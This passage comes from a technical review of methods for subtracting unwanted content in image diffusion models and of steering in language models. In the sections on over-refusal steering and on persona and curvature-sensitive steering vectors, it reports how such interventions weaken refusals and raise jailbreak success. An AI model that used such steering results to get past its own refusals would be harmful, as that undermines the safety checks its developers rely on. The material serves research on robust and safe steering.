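However, SuppressEOT needs the unwanted object to have its own word in the prompt, and "a photo of Charlie Chaplin" has no word for the mustache. Koh and colleagues looked at which parts of the image respond to each word and found that the mustache region responds strongly to his name, presumably because most training images captioned with his name show him with a mustache.

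They also measured this binding by comparing the embeddings of "Steve Jobs" and "Steve Jobs with glasses". If the name already implies glasses, adding "with glasses" should change the embedding little. They divided the length of the difference by the length of the original embedding, and in one set of layers got 0.64 for "Steve Jobs" and 1.04 for "man". All ten of their test subjects had a lower ratio than a general word such as "man" or "thing".

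### Subtracting the mustache from the name

A negative prompt acts on the finished prediction, whereas Koh and colleagues change the name's contribution inside the network. To do this, they encode the word "mustache" on its own and use the result, which they call the delta vector. This requires no training.

They apply the vector in the cross-attention layers, where the image takes in information from the prompt. Each patch of the image produces a query. Each encoded word produces a key, which determines where in the image the word has its effect, and a value, which determines what it adds there. The better a word's key matches a patch's query, the more of that word's value the patch receives.

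The method leaves the original name in place and adds a copy of it, with the vector applied in opposite directions to the key and the value:

- copy's key = key projection of (name + 1.3 × mustache)
- copy's value = value projection of (name − 1.3 × mustache)

The extra mustache in the key makes patches where a mustache would appear attend to it. Those patches then receive the value, which encodes Chaplin minus a mustache.

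Some invented numbers show why both changes matter. Suppose that at the upper lip, the keys for "Charlie Chaplin" and "mustache" each score 2. The copy then scores 2 + 1.3 × 2 = 4.6 and the original scores 2, so the copy gets 93% of the attention they share. If the name's value contains 1 unit of mustache, the copy's contains 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, and the lip receives 0.07 × 1 + 0.93 × (−0.3) = −0.21 units. If only the value is changed, the original and the copy split the attention evenly, and the lip receives 0.35. If only the key is changed, the lip still receives 1.

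Koh and colleagues found the same order when they tested the key and the value separately. The detection score was 0.049 with only the key changed, 0.037 with only the value changed and 0.012 with both changed. These scores come from a different detector than the scores below. The copy also draws some attention elsewhere in the image, so the full method keeps only the largest changes and restores the original image in other places.

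### How well it works

To test the method, Koh and colleagues built the Strongly Entangled Prompts Benchmark from ten subjects that Stable Diffusion consistently draws with particular content. The pairs are Steve Jobs and glasses, Superman and his cape, a camera and its lens, a radio and its dial, a backpack and its zipper, a bed and its pillow, a bicycle and its pedals, a shirt and its buttons, a candle and its light, and a rhinoceros and its horn. Chaplin is an extra example outside the benchmark. For each pair, they generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 50 people chose the result that best suppressed the unwanted content.

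| Method | Detection score | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 0.314 | – |
| Negative prompt | 0.265 | 4.5% |
| SuppressEOT | 0.389 | 1.4% |
| Prompt-to-Prompt (turns down attention to a word) | 0.392 | 2.2% |
| Inst-Inpaint (trained to erase objects from images) | 0.220 | 1.9% |
| Delta vector | 0.113 | 86.5% |

The negative prompt lowered the detection score by 16%, and the delta vector lowered it by 64%. SuppressEOT and Prompt-to-Prompt did worse than no suppression. Both methods require the prompt to mention the unwanted content, so Koh and colleagues added phrases such as "without glasses", which may have made the content more likely to appear.

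Koh and colleagues chose these subjects because the unwanted content appears almost every time, yet the score without suppression is only 0.314. The detector probably misses many small details, such as zippers and buttons. The scores can therefore be used to compare methods, but not to estimate how often the unwanted content, such as a camera's lens, still appears.

The test is also small, with ten pairs, one older image model and one prompt template. The published scores are averages over all the pairs, so one or two easy pairs could account for much of the gain. In several pairs, the unwanted content is part of the wanted object, and it isn't obvious what a correct picture of a camera without a lens would look like.

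Personalized models, which users fine-tune on a few photographs of one subject, are a harder case. If the subject is a bowl that contains berries, the model learns the berries as part of the bowl, and fine-tuning can also weaken its general knowledge of what "berry" means. Koh and colleagues tested three such subjects with DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method, and generated 1,000 images of each. The table shows how closely the images matched the unwanted word according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Lower scores are better.

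| Subject and unwanted content | No suppression | Negative prompt | Inst-Inpaint | Delta vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, berries | 24.3 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 14.1 |
| Figure, cape | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Toy duck, yellow | 17.2 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 14.3 |

The negative prompt had almost no effect on the cape. The delta vector worked for all three subjects, but its ordinary version sometimes altered the subject too. Koh and colleagues could reduce these unwanted changes by learning the vector from a photograph in which someone had marked the unwanted region. When people compared the two versions, 73% preferred the learned vector.

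### When an image loses something wanted

Inst-Inpaint had the best score for the yellow duck because it removed the duck. Less than 1% of raters preferred its images, while 95% preferred the delta vector's. Inst-Inpaint also removed the camera along with the lens, which may have helped it get the second-best detection score in the main benchmark, since a detector that checks only for lenses counts a missing camera as a success.

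Li and colleagues and Koh and colleagues also report an inverted FID, which is even less able to separate the two. It treats a larger difference from the original images as stronger suppression, so a method also scores better if it changes the wanted content. Li and colleagues acknowledge that negative prompts often change an image's structure and style, and negative prompts had the best inverted FID in their tests with real photographs.

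Ordinary negative prompts can also remove wanted things. In one test by Koulischer and colleagues, a negative prompt meant to be unrelated to the picture removed all the people from it. They think this happened because the prompt contained the word "Kids".

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that unwanted content survives removal and wanted content gets damaged for the same reason, which is that the two overlap. They tested thirteen methods for removing object categories from Stable Diffusion 1.4, some that change the model's weights and some that work during generation. After removing horses, for example, they checked whether the prompt "a jockey at the racetrack" still produced a horse and whether the model could still generate donkeys.

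None of the methods did well on both tests. With STEREO, which retrains the model aggressively, the removed object returned through indirect prompts only 3.5% of the time, but the method scored 18 out of 100 for preserving similar objects. SuppressEOT scored 85.1 for preservation, but the removed object returned 24.5% of the time.

To explain this, Wang and colleagues recorded activations in one cross-attention layer and estimated how much of each object's region other objects share. They call this share κ. Their main result is a lower limit on the damage:

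average change to other concepts ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability with which any prompt can still produce the removed object, and L limits how fast that probability can change as activations move. If a prompt always produces a horse, the edit must move its activation by at least (1 − ε) / L to lower the probability to ε. Since a share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, the edit moves some of their activations too. The proof assumes that an edit must move every activation in the region, including that of a donkey prompt that lands there. The limit would not apply to a method that could tell the horse and donkey prompts apart by other means.

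As expected, STEREO did the most damage where the estimated overlap was highest. Its preservation score was 32 for castles (κ = 0.27) and 2 for dogs (κ = 0.89). But some of this isn't really collateral damage, because the "neighbors" of dogs include puppies and labradors, and a developer who wants no dogs presumably wants no puppies either. Likewise, mares alone account for 0.78 of the 0.81 overlap for horses. The damage to donkeys is more convincing evidence of collateral damage. The low score for castles also suggests that STEREO does a lot of damage even where the overlap is small.

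*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) reports both kinds of failure in six concept-erasure methods, most of which edit the model's weights. The tests used 5,056 prompts that combine 79 objects with sizes, colors and materials. The methods lowered detection of the removed concepts from about 92% to 23–35%, but detection of everything else also fell, from about 92% to 53–68%. They did more damage to objects similar to the removed one, so erasing "red car" affected red buses. Yet erasing a broad category such as "vehicle" often left cars intact. Attributes also moved to the wrong object more often. Removing "couch", for example, could turn a blue couch into a blue potted plant.

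### Refusals that belong together

Over-refusal may be the closest match in language models to Chaplin's mustache. It occurs when a model declines a harmless question because it resembles a harmful one. Developers want to remove these refusals but keep refusals of harmful requests.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé used five methods to steer four chat models away from over-refusal. The table shows results for a vector made from average activation differences. Its training examples included refusals of harmful requests, to help preserve those refusals. Each cell gives the values before and after steering. Safety is 1 minus a harmfulness score, so higher is better.

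| Model | Harmless questions answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The steering looks fairly precise on plain requests, but all four models became less safe when tested with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past a model's refusals. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed most of the damage.

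One of the other methods makes the same correction as the protected row in the two-direction example. It takes the over-refusal direction, keeps only the part at right angles to the proper-refusal direction, and removes that part from the model's activations. This protected ordinary refusals, as safety on plain requests fell by at most 0.03, but safety under jailbreaks still fell by 0.09 to 0.25.

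Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that harmful requests with a jailbreak produce activations close to those of harmless requests, so steering that makes the model answer one kind also makes it answer the other. They base this on a two-dimensional plot of the activations, which fits the results but doesn't prove that this similarity caused them.

### Side effects on other behaviors

Other studies test for side effects on much broader sets of behaviors. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then used 18 datasets to measure the effects in their benchmark *SteeringSafety* (first released as *SteeringControl*). Three of their five methods add a vector to the model's activations, and the other two remove or reset the activations' component along a vector.

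For the steered behavior, the paper measures how much of the possible improvement the method achieved. An increase from 80% to 85% counts as 0.25 because it covers a quarter of the distance to 100%. For everything else, the paper squares each change in score, averages the squares and takes the square root, so changes of +10, −10 and 0 points give 8.2 points. It calls this measure entanglement, though the measure only shows that scores moved together, and it counts improvements as well as damage.

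Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviors, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, changed much more, and one score worsened by as much as 76%. Removing refusal usually made models more sycophantic. Reducing hallucination shifted political views up to 28% to the left in one model and up to 25% to the right in another.

Applying steering only to prompts that seemed to need it reduced side effects in most cases but did not eliminate them. It worked poorly for bias because the prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that the method switched on too often. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models may pack many features into overlapping directions.

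*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how each of about 50 steering vectors affected 67 behaviors in each of three models. Between 33% and 50% of the vector-behavior pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. Most were small, with a median of 0.20–0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, but random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. A single pattern, from short answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation. Many side effects on traits such as initiative or depth of explanation may therefore come from one general change in style.

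Steering toward one trait also often changed a second, while steering toward the second either left the first unchanged or changed it the opposite way. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. Overlap between two steering directions can't produce this asymmetry on its own, because their cosine similarity is the same in either order. In Ong and colleagues' data, cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

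Studies disagree on whether a steering vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction predicts its effect on refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. Some vectors raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points, while others lowered it by up to 50. In five of the six models, cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the differences between vectors. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction also weakened the effect, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found that similarity did not predict the effect.

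The two studies used different prompts, which could explain this. The 85% figure comes from harmful requests with a simple jailbreak, while Ong and colleagues used a mix of everyday and borderline requests without jailbreaks. Overlap with refusal may matter most when the model is already close to switching between refusing and answering. Either way, low similarity to the refusal direction is poor evidence that a vector is safe.

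Side effects can also occur when developers use steering vectors during training. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on examples of an unwanted trait while adding the vector for that trait. The vector is meant to supply the trait so that the model doesn't need to learn it, and developers remove the vector afterwards. With hallucination vectors, the trait mostly survived, and its score stayed at 70% or above in every model. But the jailbreak success rate fell from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The vector affected refusal more than hallucination, and in this case the side effect was useful.

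Part of that gain may only restore refusal that the hallucination examples had weakened. Sycophancy vectors had smaller effects, and the direction of those effects varied across the three safety tests. Each result comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models during generation, which brought both traits below 6%. They did not measure safety there, so we can infer little about subtraction from the side effects they found.

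Written instructions have side effects too, but steering has not yet improved on them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for adding concepts to the answers of two Gemma 2 models. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt did without also causing more side effects overall. Like Tang and colleagues' safety tests, these tests did not involve subtraction.

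### Different models or different measurements?

Studies of images mostly report unwanted content that survives, while studies of language models mostly report side effects. Much of this difference comes from how researchers chose their cases:

| Study | How the researchers chose cases | Failure this makes easier to find |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, images | Prompts that almost always produce the unwanted content | Survival |
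| Siu and colleagues, language | Steering settings that worked best on the target behavior | Side effects |
| Ong and colleagues, language | Only vectors that reliably changed their own behavior | Side effects |
| Wang and colleagues, images | Tests of both indirect prompts and similar objects | Both |

Ong and colleagues started with 67 behaviors but excluded 15 to 20 per model as steering targets because the vectors did not reliably change them. This exclusion makes sense in a study of side effects, but it removes most cases in which an unwanted behavior persists despite steering. Koh and colleagues instead collected prompts with content that is hard to remove.

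Unwanted behaviors do survive steering in language models, but researchers usually call this low effectiveness. In Siu and colleagues' tests, even successful attempts to reduce bias achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement, and one type of hallucination hardly changed in two of the three models. We can't tell from these results whether the behavior survived because it was bound to something else or because the steering vector was poor. A comparison like "Steve Jobs" with and without glasses could help tell these causes apart, but studies of language models rarely include one.

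Some failures are also easier to measure than others with the available tools. An object detector can check thousands of images for a mustache, but deciding whether the man is still recognizably Chaplin takes another model or human raters. For language models, researchers can rerun existing tests of bias, refusal and knowledge after steering. But tests of closely related behaviors are fairly new. Of twelve earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight checked fluency or general performance, two checked related behaviors, and none checked whether those behaviors held up under attack.

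Some image researchers now use measures much like those for language models. *CASL* (2026) divides the change in the attribute being edited by the average change in all the others, and Siu and colleagues report a similar ratio of effectiveness to side effects. A high ratio can be misleading because a method that has little effect can still get one. One method that Siu and colleagues tested had ratios above 7 for bias in two models, despite its low effectiveness.

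One difference probably does come from the models. A mustache occupies one region of the image, so Koh and colleagues can limit the subtraction to the upper lip and restore the rest. Sycophancy can affect which facts a language model mentions, how it phrases them and whether it agrees at all, so a developer can't limit the subtraction to one part of the answer and restore the rest.

It is less clear that bindings in image models come mainly from the text encoder, where Koh and colleagues make their correction. Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap between their five target objects and similar objects in the text encoder of FLUX, a newer model, but removing a target still damaged similar objects. In such a model, the network that generates the image may bind the features, in which case subtracting from an encoded name might work less well.

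A fair comparison would choose pairs of wanted and unwanted features in the same way for both kinds of model, then score each output for both features. Goyal and Daumé come closest to this for language models, and Wang and colleagues for image models. In both studies, the methods that removed the most unwanted content often did the most damage to related content.

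## When subtraction comes at the wrong time or strengthens the behavior

Entanglement can cause subtraction to damage something a developer wants to keep, but subtraction can also strengthen the behavior it was meant to suppress. Researchers have reported this in both kinds of model. In language models, some inputs respond to a steering vector in the opposite direction from the one intended. In image models, a negative prompt that acts only during the first few denoising steps can create the object it names. The reversal in image models depends on timing, but the one in language models occurs even when timing cannot be a factor.

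### Inputs that respond in reverse

A steering vector can work on average and still backfire on many individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this for each question separately, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most sets came from a large collection that a language model wrote to test other models' personalities, beliefs and goals. For each set, they used contrastive activation addition to compute a vector from 40% of the questions, then tested it on another 50%.

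They applied each vector at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the log-odds of the answer that matched the behavior, and fitted a straight line to the seven values. They call the slope of this line steerability. It corresponds to a in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, measured separately for each question. If the slope is negative, the input is anti-steerable, so subtracting the vector tends to strengthen the behavior. Because the line is fitted to both positive and negative strengths, the slope can't show whether subtraction alone would have strengthened the behavior.

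The slopes varied widely for every behavior, and some were negative. In several sets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable, meaning that their slopes were negative. The slopes clustered around one typical value where steering worked well, but often formed two clusters where it worked poorly, sometimes with one below zero.

Some of this variation has nothing to do with the behavior. Many vectors worked better when the matching answer had a particular letter, even though that answer was A on half of the questions and B on the other half, which should have canceled the letters out of the vector. A vector for self-awareness worked better with A, for example, and one for accepting a neutral change of goals worked better with B. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", vectors generally worked better when the matching answer was "Yes".

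Suppose that one unit of steering raises the log-odds of the behavior by 0.5 and also raises the log-odds of answer A over answer B by 1. These invented numbers give:

| Matching answer | Effect through the behavior | Effect through the letter | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The vector works on average, but half of the questions are anti-steerable, meaning that steering pushes the answer in the opposite direction from the one intended. An ordinary preference for answer A wouldn't cause this, because it would add the same amount to the log-odds at every steering strength and leave the slope unchanged, so the usual corrections for answer bias don't fix the problem.

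In many sets, the answer labels left much of the variation unexplained. A badly chosen layer doesn't seem to explain it either. Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the sets where steering worked worst, and nearly always got the same layer. The two models also largely agreed on which sets were steerable, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that steerability depends more on the questions, or the concepts behind them, than on a quirk of one model.

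Developers usually compute a vector once and then use it under many different prompts. To test whether this works, Tan and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt or the user's message telling the model to have or not have a trait, such as "You are a sycophant." Behaviors that were steerable under the original prompt mostly remained so. The rank correlation between steerability under the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was somewhat weaker on average under the changed prompts.

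Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behavior more. This correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but it matters for strongly encoded behaviors because a developer may compute a vector while the model behaves normally and need it when a prompt has made the unwanted behavior very likely. Vectors computed under the two kinds of prompt also differed more in direction when the model's behavior differed more.

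### A vector that fails with either sign

Tan and colleagues' vectors often push behavior in the right direction on average, even though some inputs are anti-steerable. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports vectors whose average effect is in the wrong direction. The team steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters toward four goals: positive sentiment, honest disagreement with misconceptions, respectful replies to provocative prompts, and refusal of harmful requests. Adding a vector for honest disagreement amounts to subtracting one for sycophancy.

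They found that the vector had the wrong sign at most layers for three of the four goals. The sign was wrong in all three models for honest disagreement, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for refusal, and only in Llama for respectful replies.

The evidence from single words is weak. The researchers took the probability of a first word that suits the goal, subtracted the probability of one that doesn't, and counted a negative result as a reversal. As written, this formula doesn't compare the steered model with the unsteered one, so the unsuitable word may have been more likely even before steering. Random directions also produced "reversals" on 60–86% of inputs in most conditions. If the formula measured only the effect of steering, we would expect about half. The average scores for the supposedly inverted vectors were close to zero, such as −0.028 for honest disagreement in Mistral-7B.

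The tests with full answers are more convincing because they include an unsteered baseline. Vectors meant to strengthen refusal reduced it from 78% to as low as 36% in Qwen and from 62% to as low as 24% in Llama. If these vectors had simply pointed the wrong way, subtracting them should have raised refusal above the baseline. The table shows results for one layer of each model, with 50 answers per condition. The last column gives results for a corrected vector.

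| Model | No steering | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Corrected vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 44% | 68% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24% | 38% | 74–76% |

Subtracting the vector reduced refusals, as intended, but adding it reduced them even more.

Azizi and colleagues explain this through curvature. For each direction in activation space, they estimated how quickly the effect of steering changes as the steering vector moves in that direction. They call the 15 directions with the most curvature "sharp". Small movements along these directions can change the model's output a lot, in ways that vary from input to input. They correct a steering vector by subtracting the part that lies along the sharp directions.

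This part usually makes up 1–5% of the vector's squared length, which makes it about 10–22% as long as the whole vector. When the researchers steered with this part alone, their single-word measure showed reversals on 53–100% of inputs across all 36 combinations of model, goal and layer. In full answers, the corrected vector did better than the original in all 25 conditions they tested.

They suspect that the sharp directions reflect surface features, such as word choice and format, and that a vector inverts when these features happen to occur with the opposite behavior in its training examples. Each vector came from only 20 pairs of examples, so such coincidences are plausible. The experiments show that removing the sharp part helps, but they don't directly test what it represents.

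Steering strength may also explain some of the reversal. The refusal tests used a strength of 5, the highest in the study. At lower strengths, the uncorrected vector made Qwen refuse more, at least on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It refused 4% of these without steering and 16% at a strength of 1, and it fully refused 53% at a strength of 2. The vector may therefore point roughly in the right direction and reduce refusal only when applied too strongly.

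### Why a negative prompt arrives late

A steering vector can be applied from the first token, but a negative prompt can only act on what the network recognizes in a half-finished image. Ban and colleagues studied when this recognition happens in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 denoising steps. They recorded attention maps, which show how strongly each word in a prompt is connected to each part of the image.

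In one example, the ordinary prompt described a woman with glasses, and the attention for "glasses" settled on her face within the first four steps. When "glasses" was in the negative prompt instead, its attention didn't reach her face until the eighth step. The negative prompt doesn't mention a woman, so "glasses" can't be connected to a face until the ordinary prompt has produced one.

To measure the delay more generally, Ban and colleagues took ten pairs of prompts and ten random starting images for each. They divided the strength of attention to the negative word, such as "glasses", by the strength of attention to the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt, such as "woman". For nouns, the ratio started near 1, peaked around step 5 and fell as the object disappeared. For adjectives, it started below 1 and leveled off around step 10. An adjective such as "rusty" can't take effect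 until the coin it describes is visible.

Ban and colleagues think a negative prompt deletes an object when the positive and negative predictions both contain it in the same place, so that subtracting one from the other cancels it. They support this with examples in which timing decides the outcome. In a successful removal of a potted plant, the negative prompt's attention reached the plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed one, it reached the right corner only at step 8, when the plant had almost finished forming, and the subtraction changed only small details. These images were selected, so they illustrate the explanation but don't show how often it holds.

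A second experiment started the negative prompt at different steps. In one typical case, removing the object took about 10 steps of subtraction when the negative prompt started at step 1 but only about 4 when it started at step 6, so most of the early subtraction was wasted. When the negative prompt started after step 11, it no longer removed the object however long it continued, because the image had already settled.

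Ban and colleagues recommend using the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. They tested this on 6,000 image captions, with five random seeds each. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, listed the objects in each original image and then judged whether they had disappeared. Subtracting at every step removed 63% of the objects, while the shorter window removed 54%. (The table's caption swaps these numbers, but the reported ratio between them fits only this reading.) However, GPT-4V judged the images from the shorter window to be closer to the originals in 83% of comparisons. Timing therefore strongly affects the rest of the picture, but choosing a good window doesn't make removal reliable.

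Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility*, describe a similar delay in video models. To prevent physically impossible events, they had a language model write negative prompts describing specific violations. For a video of water condensing on cold glass, the negative prompt described droplets covering the glass from the start.

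Their analysis adds a reason for the delay. In the earliest steps, the video is almost pure noise, so the predictions for the ordinary prompt and the negative prompt hardly differ and there is little to subtract. Yet these steps determine the overall layout. By the time the predictions differ more, the network is making both from a video that the ordinary prompt has already shaped.

Hao and colleagues rescale the difference to a fixed length so that subtraction has its full effect from the first step. They also compute the negative prediction from a second video that develops separately. Both changes helped, and the complete method made videos from CogVideoX-5B and Wan2.1-14B more physically plausible.

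Hao and colleagues recommend subtracting more in the early steps, while Ban and colleagues recommend not subtracting in those steps at all. The two recommendations suit different goals. Removing a plant without disturbing the rest of the room works best after the room has taken shape in the image, but changing how an event unfolds requires subtracting before the layout is fixed.

### How a brief negative prompt can create an object

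Using a negative prompt only in the early steps can also add the object it was meant to exclude, which Ban and colleagues call reverse activation. They found that using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps could put glasses into an image that would otherwise have had none. The glasses did not appear when the negative prompt stayed on for longer.

Ban and colleagues' explanation starts with an image that is still mostly a uniform background, such as a blue sky. A faint outline of a tower in that sky would be unusual, so the model tends to smooth it away unless the prompt asks for a tower. A negative prompt for "tower" subtracts a tower-like pattern from the sky, which also leaves a tower-shaped mark, just as painting around a stencil leaves its shape. The nearest realistic image now contains a tower, and the prediction for the ordinary prompt shifts toward one. They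 call this the inducing effect.

While the negative prompt is active, its subtraction outweighs this shift. Suppose the ordinary prediction now pushes toward a tower with a strength of 2 and the negative prompt pushes away with a strength of 3, so the sampler moves away from the tower by 1. If the sampler drops the negative prompt after three steps, only the push of 2 toward the tower remains, and the later steps complete the tower.

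To test the inducing effect, Ban and colleagues measured how far the ordinary prediction pointed in the direction of the negative one, for five pairs of prompts and ten seeds each. As they expected, it pointed further in that direction when they used the negative prompt. The second part of their explanation, the momentum effect, is that predictions keep their direction from one step to the next. They report cosine similarities of up to 99.5% between consecutive predictions as evidence.

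That number is less informative than it looks because two consecutive images contain almost the same noise, so any good noise predictor would produce similar outputs for both. A better test would separate out the shared noise and check whether the shift toward the tower persists after the negative prompt is removed.

Ban and colleagues illustrate reverse activation with only two examples, so it isn't clear how often it happens. It also requires turning the negative prompt off early, whereas ordinary software keeps it on until the last step. Hao and colleagues' method also subtracts strongly from the beginning, but it doesn't stop early, so it doesn't create the same conditions. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) suggests that reverse activation can be useful for pushing images of a familiar category toward forms the model wouldn't normally generate.

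### When the model takes only a few steps

A negative prompt can cancel an unwanted object only if the predictions from the positive and negative prompts place it in roughly the same part of the image. A model that takes many steps changes the image gradually, so the negative prompt's prediction has time to adjust to the layout. Models that finish in one to eight steps leave little time for this adjustment.

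*Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem in terms of the clean image that each prediction implies. A few-step model moves so far in a single step that the prompt and the negative prompt lead to substantially different images, and subtracting one from the other produces artifacts. Jain and colleagues describe the opposite problem, guidance collapse, in which the predictions become too similar.

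*VSF* gives an example with a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The prompt described a Canadian winter landscape, and the negative prompt included "lake". The standard rule left the lake in the image and made the trees' colors unnaturally intense. Such models normally run without guidance, so even a moderate guidance scale takes them outside their usual conditions.

Like He and colleagues' method, Normalized Attention Guidance subtracts inside the attention layers. It takes what each patch of the image receives from the prompt and from the negative prompt, and computes

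extrapolated = prompt output + φ × (prompt output − negative output)

and then limits the result in two ways. It shrinks the extrapolated output if its total size exceeds τ times that of the prompt output, and it mixes what remains with the original prompt output in the proportion α.

Suppose that the prompt output for one patch is (2, 1) and the negative output is (1, 3), where the second number tracks glasses. With the default settings for the image model FLUX (φ = 4, τ = 2.5 and α = 0.25), the calculation goes as follows:

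| Stage | Other content | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt output | 2 | 1 |
| After extrapolation | 6 | −7 |
| After the size limit | 3.5 | −4.0 |
| After mixing | 2.4 | −0.3 |

The glasses disappear from this patch, and the rest stays close to its original value. Without the two limits, image quality dropped quickly once φ exceeded 5.

The method improved every few-step model that Chen and colleagues tested. FID fell from 25.5 to 24.5 on FLUX-Schnell, which takes four steps, and from 26.2 to 24.0 on NitroSD-Realism, which takes one. In a user study on FLUX-Schnell, people preferred the guided images for visual appeal by 34 percentage points. But nearly all these results used the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry", so they mostly measure image quality and provide little evidence about removing objects. The researchers acknowledge that the method sometimes fails to suppress a concept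 completely.

In an extra experiment, Chen and colleagues stopped their guidance after the first quarter of the steps, a schedule similar to the one that made glasses appear, and kept most of the benefit. On SDXL with 25 steps, FID was 23.3 without the method, 21.8 with early guidance only and 20.9 with guidance throughout. Stopping early therefore doesn't always cause reverse activation, although blurriness is a property of the whole image and may behave differently from an object.

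*VSF* tests removal more directly. Its method, Value Sign Flip, puts the words of the positive and negative prompts into the same attention calculation and reverses the sign of what the negative words contribute. The strength of the subtraction therefore adapts to the image at every step. A patch that looks like a wheel attends more to the negative word "wheels" and receives a larger subtraction, while a patch of sky changes little.

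Reversing the sign of the whole encoded prompt had almost no effect. Doing so would also reverse the part of the word that attention uses to locate wheels, so the subtraction would no longer reach the right patches. Koh and colleagues' delta vector likewise removes the unwanted content from the value but leaves it in the key.

The benchmark consists of 200 prompts that ask for an object without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels, with two images per prompt. A language model that accepts images judged the results. All rows use a few-step model except the last:

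| Method | Unwanted part absent | Prompt followed | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.968 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, default | 22.0% | 99.3% | 0.968 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, retuned for removal | 32.0% | 97.5% | 0.901 |
| NASA (subtracts attention outputs without limits) | 38.0% | 97.0% | 0.867 |
| Value Sign Flip, quality setting | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.986 |
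| Value Sign Flip, strong setting | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.952 |
| Standard negative prompt, 28 steps | 30.0% | 100% | 0.956 |

Without guidance, the part appeared in about 80% of images, even though some prompts hinted at its absence with words such as "empty". Value Sign Flip at its strong setting lowered the log-odds of the part by about 1.6, while the default version of Normalized Attention Guidance lowered them by about 0.15. The comparison somewhat favors Value Sign Flip, because its developers built the benchmark and Chen and colleagues designed Normalized Attention Guidance mainly for quality. In a check of 20 images per method, human labelers found the part absent in 55% of images from Value Sign Flip at its quality setting, compared with 25% for the retuned version of Normalized Attention Guidance and 15% for NASA.

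Having few steps therefore explains why the standard rule fails in fast models, but removal is also difficult with more steps. With 28 steps, where the rule can work normally, the unwanted part still remained in 70% of images. Even the best few-step method left it in nearly half.

### Whether the two reversals share a cause

The experiments show that only one of the two reversals depends on timing. Tan and colleagues' models answered each question with one letter, and the researchers added the vector only at the last position before that letter. The vector could not have acted earlier or later, so a delay can't explain the reversal. In their examples, Ban and colleagues kept the prompt and the negative prompt the same and changed only the steps at which the negative prompt was active, and this determined whether the glasses appeared.

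The remedies differ for the same reason. A user can avoid reverse activation by keeping the negative prompt on or starting it later. Changing the schedule wouldn't help with a question where the vector favors the wrong letter. In that case, the developer needs a vector that reflects the behavior better or a method that adapts to the input.

Ban and colleagues report that adding and subtracting a tower pattern in an image model can both produce a tower. Azizi and colleagues found that adding and subtracting a refusal vector in a language model both reduced refusal. In each case, reversing the sign of the intervention didn't reverse its effect, as it would if the model responded linearly. The proposed causes differ, though. The tower comes from the image model repairing an unrealistic picture over several steps, while the loss of refusal seems to come from a few sensitive directions in the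 vector, perhaps made worse by excessive strength.

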